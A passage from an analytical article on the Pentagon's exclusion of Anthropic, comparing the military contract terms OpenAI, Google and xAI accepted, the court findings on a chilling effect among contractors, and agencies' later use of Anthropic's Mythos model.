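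A much better test would compare similar customers with different exposure to the Pentagon. Suppose spending on Claude doubled at engineering firms with no military work but rose by only 40 percent at those with defense contracts. If spending had been growing at the same rate in both groups before February, the gap would be a fair estimate of the damage. Anthropic has the data for this comparison, but its public figures don't separate the two groups.

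### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Anthropic's rivals all accepted some version of the Pentagon's standard, but their terms differed.

xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline, without announcing limits of its own. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and published parts of the contract. It permits all lawful purposes, but rules out letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

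OpenAI also kept some technical safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud, which makes them hard to install on a drone. It also keeps control of its own safety software and assigns employees with security clearances to the work. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He had an interest in criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer, but the weapons clause adds little to rules that already bound the Pentagon.

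The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose on classified systems. The contract reportedly says that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, so this language is closer to a statement of intent than an enforceable ban.

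OpenAI's terms complicate the Pentagon's argument about control. They let OpenAI operate its own safety software, which can block a request while an officer is waiting. Anthropic couldn't do this with Claude Gov. If the only danger were that a supplier might interfere with a model during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried officials more. The Pentagon seems to have cared most about whether the supplier accepted, in writing, that the government decides which lawful uses are permissible.

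These agreements show how competition among developers gave the government more leverage, but they don't show that any company retrained a model to suit the Pentagon. Hegseth could threaten to drop Anthropic because others were ready to take its place, and each rival that signed made it harder for the next one to hold out. A common position among the leading developers would have been more difficult to break, though competition law might have limited how far they could coordinate.

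### What other companies learned

Judge Lin found that the measures threatened to discourage companies and their employees from speaking. In a brief she quotes, trade associations for government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and members who had to re-engineer their products to keep Pentagon work. The associations said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

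Most of this evidence is testimony about fear from people who wanted Anthropic to win, yet many of them supported it publicly. The D.C. Circuit received 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from OpenAI and Google employees in their personal capacities. Microsoft, a large military supplier, filed a brief for Anthropic in California. OpenAI publicly opposed the supply chain designation even as it took the Pentagon's business.

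But people who stay silent out of fear don't file briefs, so the briefs can't show how common that silence is. A researcher could count how often each developer's executives discussed military uses of AI before and after February 27, and compare companies that sell to the Pentagon with companies that don't. A drop only among the suppliers would be good evidence of a chilling effect. Another sign may be that developers stop asking for contract restrictions they used to request.

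Several law firms advised contractors in the spring to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation doesn't require that, but a company with thousands of employees may find a complete ban simpler than proving that nobody used Claude on a Pentagon project. If many contractors reason this way, they will bring about part of the boycott that the California court blocked.

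### Mythos and the government's own needs

On April 7, a month after the designations, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which would use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together. Around that time, news outlets reported that OMB was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

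Judge Lin took this interest as evidence that officials didn't really believe Anthropic might sabotage its own software. The government offered no evidence to explain the apparent contradiction. One possible explanation is that distrust of a supplier can reasonably depend on the task. An agency could run Mythos on isolated computers to look for flaws in its own code, and check each result, while still refusing to rely on Claude in a military operation.

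The episode also shows that excluding a supplier can harm the government. An agency loses almost nothing by dropping a chatbot if another drafts memos equally well, but dropping a model that finds security flaws the others miss leaves those flaws for an enemy to find. A developer with a clearly better product therefore has some leverage, at least until a rival catches up.

That leverage had limits. Anthropic committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers, and gained regular contact with several agencies, but it did not get the Pentagon to lift the designation. Hegseth declined to reconsider it in June, almost two months after the White House meeting.
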